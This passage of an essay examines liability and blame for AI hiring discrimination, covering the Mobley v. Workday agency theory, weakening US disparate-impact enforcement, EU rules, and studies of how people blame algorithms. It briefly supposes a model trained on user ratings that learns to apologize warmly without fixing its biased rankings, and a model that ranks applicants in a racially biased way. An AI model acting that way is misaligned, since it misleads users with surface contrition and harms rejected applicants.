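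Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features did much harm, one would expect some difference. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so comparing a small number of people's experiences could easily miss a real effect. A better comparison would use the applicants' scores, ages and qualifications. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

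### How far the agency argument reaches

Chang thinks control is the most difficult part of Mobley's theory. An agent acts under the control of the person it works for, yet employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise each decision. If they have no control, Workday looks more like an independent contractor, to which Title VII would not apply in the same way.

Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. A client can't tell a lawyer how to exercise professional judgment, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Similarly, an employer can switch off a feature, check the results, overrule a score or end the contract. This argument seems right for an employer that has these powers. It is less convincing if the employer can cancel the contract but can't see or change the scores.

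Chang would not make every supplier liable. A company that only provides a database of applications supplies a tool, while one whose software scores the applicants takes part in the decision. The developer in the warehouse case falls between the two. Its model ranked the applicants, a role as substantial as Workday's alleged one, but the developer sold general access to a language model and may never have agreed to screen anyone's applicants. A company that built a hiring product on the model and sold it to employers would be more like Workday. *Mobley* does not settle how a court would treat a developer that supplies only the underlying model.

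The agency argument still rules out an important excuse. Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. An employer can say it relied on the vendor's scores. If both excuses worked, neither company would be held responsible for the result. Connecticut's law rules out the employer's excuse, and Mobley's theory would rule out the vendor's. Both companies could then be liable, and no one would have to assign part of the blame to the AI system.

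### Weaker enforcement in the United States and gaps in Europe

The US government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website. In April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money.

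None of this changed the text of Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, as Chang emphasizes. But rules against blaming the machine have little effect if nobody can bring a case, and private plaintiffs have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians. The person the warehouse model rejected doesn't know how it ranked anyone else, and probably doesn't know that a model was involved. A government agency could investigate without waiting for her to find out.

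The EU has more specific rules in its AI Act, which classifies many systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. An amendment has delayed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply to hiring systems from December 2, 2027.

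The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but its preamble states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive, which it said would make it easier to bring claims such as discrimination by a recruitment system, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. For now, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law.

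### What blaming a system can achieve

The public often can't avoid the question of whether to blame a machine, though courts can. Someone who learns that a model penalizes people for their dialect may be angry with the model before she knows who built it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that such blame can be worthwhile. They ask what benefits blaming people has, and whether blaming an AI system would have them too. Their argument leaves open whether the system deserves the blame.

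They reject retribution as a reason to blame an AI system, partly because they don't think it is good in itself for guilty people to suffer, and partly because blame doesn't seem to hurt an AI system. They think blame may work better as protest. People who protest against what slaveholders did are insisting, to themselves and to others, that nobody should have treated the victims that way, and they don't expect the slaveholders to hear them. The rejected applicant could similarly call the model's ranking racist to stand up for herself, whether or not the model can understand her.

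By blaming, we also show other people what we stand for. Altehenger and Menges give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. They think many witnesses would want to show that they oppose racism and support the customers it kept waiting. Witnesses can do both by criticizing the robot on the spot. If they say nothing until someone has identified its manufacturer, those customers might feel that nobody cared.

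Blame can start a moral conversation too. Altehenger and Menges, whose article went to press in 2023, doubted that current systems could participate fully in one because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Language models now produce explanations and apologies, though their explanations can be misleading. Even if a model can't participate fully, people can discuss its conduct with each other. If employees at the logistics company argue about whether the ranking was racist, they may start to ask why they judge forklift drivers by cover notes.

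Two further benefits depend more on the system. People often rely less on a colleague they blame, and users can likewise stop trusting a biased model with applications. Blame can also change behavior if the system learns from it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a machine that recognizes blame and adjusts, either by itself or after a human supervisor reviews the complaint. They point out that such a machine would not have weakness of will and need not look for someone else to blame.

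Criticizing a model's answers can change the model, because developers can use people's negative reactions as data for preference training. But the change may not be the one the critics wanted. If users give better ratings to a model that apologizes warmly, training may teach it to apologize without changing how it ranks people. The developer decides whether to collect complaints and what to do with them, so anyone who wants the model to change has a good reason to complain to the developer.

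Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming an AI system could distract people from a designer or company that is really at fault. They reply that their argument gives only some reason to blame systems, and that this danger can outweigh it. They add that sometimes nobody else will be blameworthy, and that sometimes whoever is at fault won't be available when a victim needs support.

Those replies are reasonable for the robot waiter, where a customer has to react immediately, but weaker for the warehouse. The applicant probably learns about the bias weeks later, from a journalist or a lawyer, and by then it should be possible to name the companies. Protest, signaling and moral conversation would all work at least as well if directed at the logistics company, which can also change its hiring and pay her. The fact that blame doesn't hurt an AI system answers the complaint that blaming it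 might be unfair, but also makes it a convenient target for a company that wants to avoid blame.

### Experiments on outrage and blame

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues describe eight studies of how people react to sex discrimination in hiring by algorithms and by humans. The participants included online volunteers, a roughly representative sample and people who worked in technology. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or to find it legally liable.

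The main reason seems to have been that participants saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision. Bigman and colleagues also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

It makes some sense to be less outraged when there is less ill will, but that does not justify the participants' more lenient view of the company's legal liability. A disparate-impact claim does not require prejudice, and an employer that never tested its software may have been careless even if no one was prejudiced against women. A company could therefore escape some criticism by automating its hiring, even if it never blames the algorithm.

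Bigman and colleagues attribute these results to participants seeing less prejudice, and therefore less to blame anyone for. The results don't show that the algorithm drew blame away from the company. Campaigners who wanted to restore the outrage could describe what the company knew and failed to check, instead of arguing about whether its algorithm was sexist.

Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) tested more directly whether people shift blame to AI, using three studies based on real moral transgressions involving AI. Participants who thought of the AI as having a more humanlike mind blamed it more. When they divided blame among everyone involved, they also gave the company a smaller share. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as other participants did.

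That difference matters because shares of blame must add up to a fixed total. Someone who gives the AI 30 of 100 points has only 70 left for everyone else, even if she is no more forgiving of the company. If she rates each party separately, she can condemn both. Asking "Who is most to blame?" in a survey also forces a trade-off, whether or not people's opinions of the company have changed.

Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a compatible conclusion from a meta-analysis of psychological experiments. When people hold an AI system morally responsible, they also assign some responsibility to its users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they don't think those parties' contributions to the system's actions were wrong. People also treat some real systems as moral agents without thinking the systems are conscious or have free will, so many people evidently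 don't share Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel.

The pattern Noh describes may not always be fair to the humans. A tester who took every reasonable precaution could get some of the blame just for being connected with the system. But the pattern is evidence against the fear that people who blame a machine will forget about everyone behind it.

### When blame for a system reduces blame for its makers

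Two parties can both be fully to blame for the same harm, so in principle a verdict against a model does not weaken the case against its developer. Problems arise when people have to divide something limited, such as money or attention.

Suppose a jury decides that the lost interview cost the applicant $40,000 and that the developer and the logistics company were equally at fault. If each pays only its own share, she receives $20,000 from each. If the jury could instead assign 40 percent of the fault to the model and split the rest equally between the companies, each would pay $12,000, and she could not collect the remaining $16,000 because the model has no money. California's AB 316 lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity", and a court that counted the AI system as one would defeat the law's purpose.

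An AI system has no money of its own. List has proposed backing such systems with assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that they or their legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. This might help a victim who can't prove that any person was careless. But a developer could set aside a small fund for the model and treat it as the limit of what anyone owes. To prevent this, the rules would have to require enough money to cover the harm the system could plausibly do, and let victims sue the developer as well.

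Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that criticizing individuals for how they use AI draws attention away from companies and governments. They cite research on climate change, in which stories about personal responsibility tended to crowd out stories about political action because public attention is limited. Their argument concerns human users. Blaming an AI system could plausibly have the same effect, though nobody has shown that it does. If every headline about the warehouse were about a racist chatbot, fewer readers would learn that the logistics company had never tested it.

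People can blame the model without producing that result if they also ask who chose it and who could have stopped it. The risk is greatest when the company itself blames the model. "Our AI made an unacceptable mistake" sounds like an admission, but it leaves out the managers' decision to use the model.
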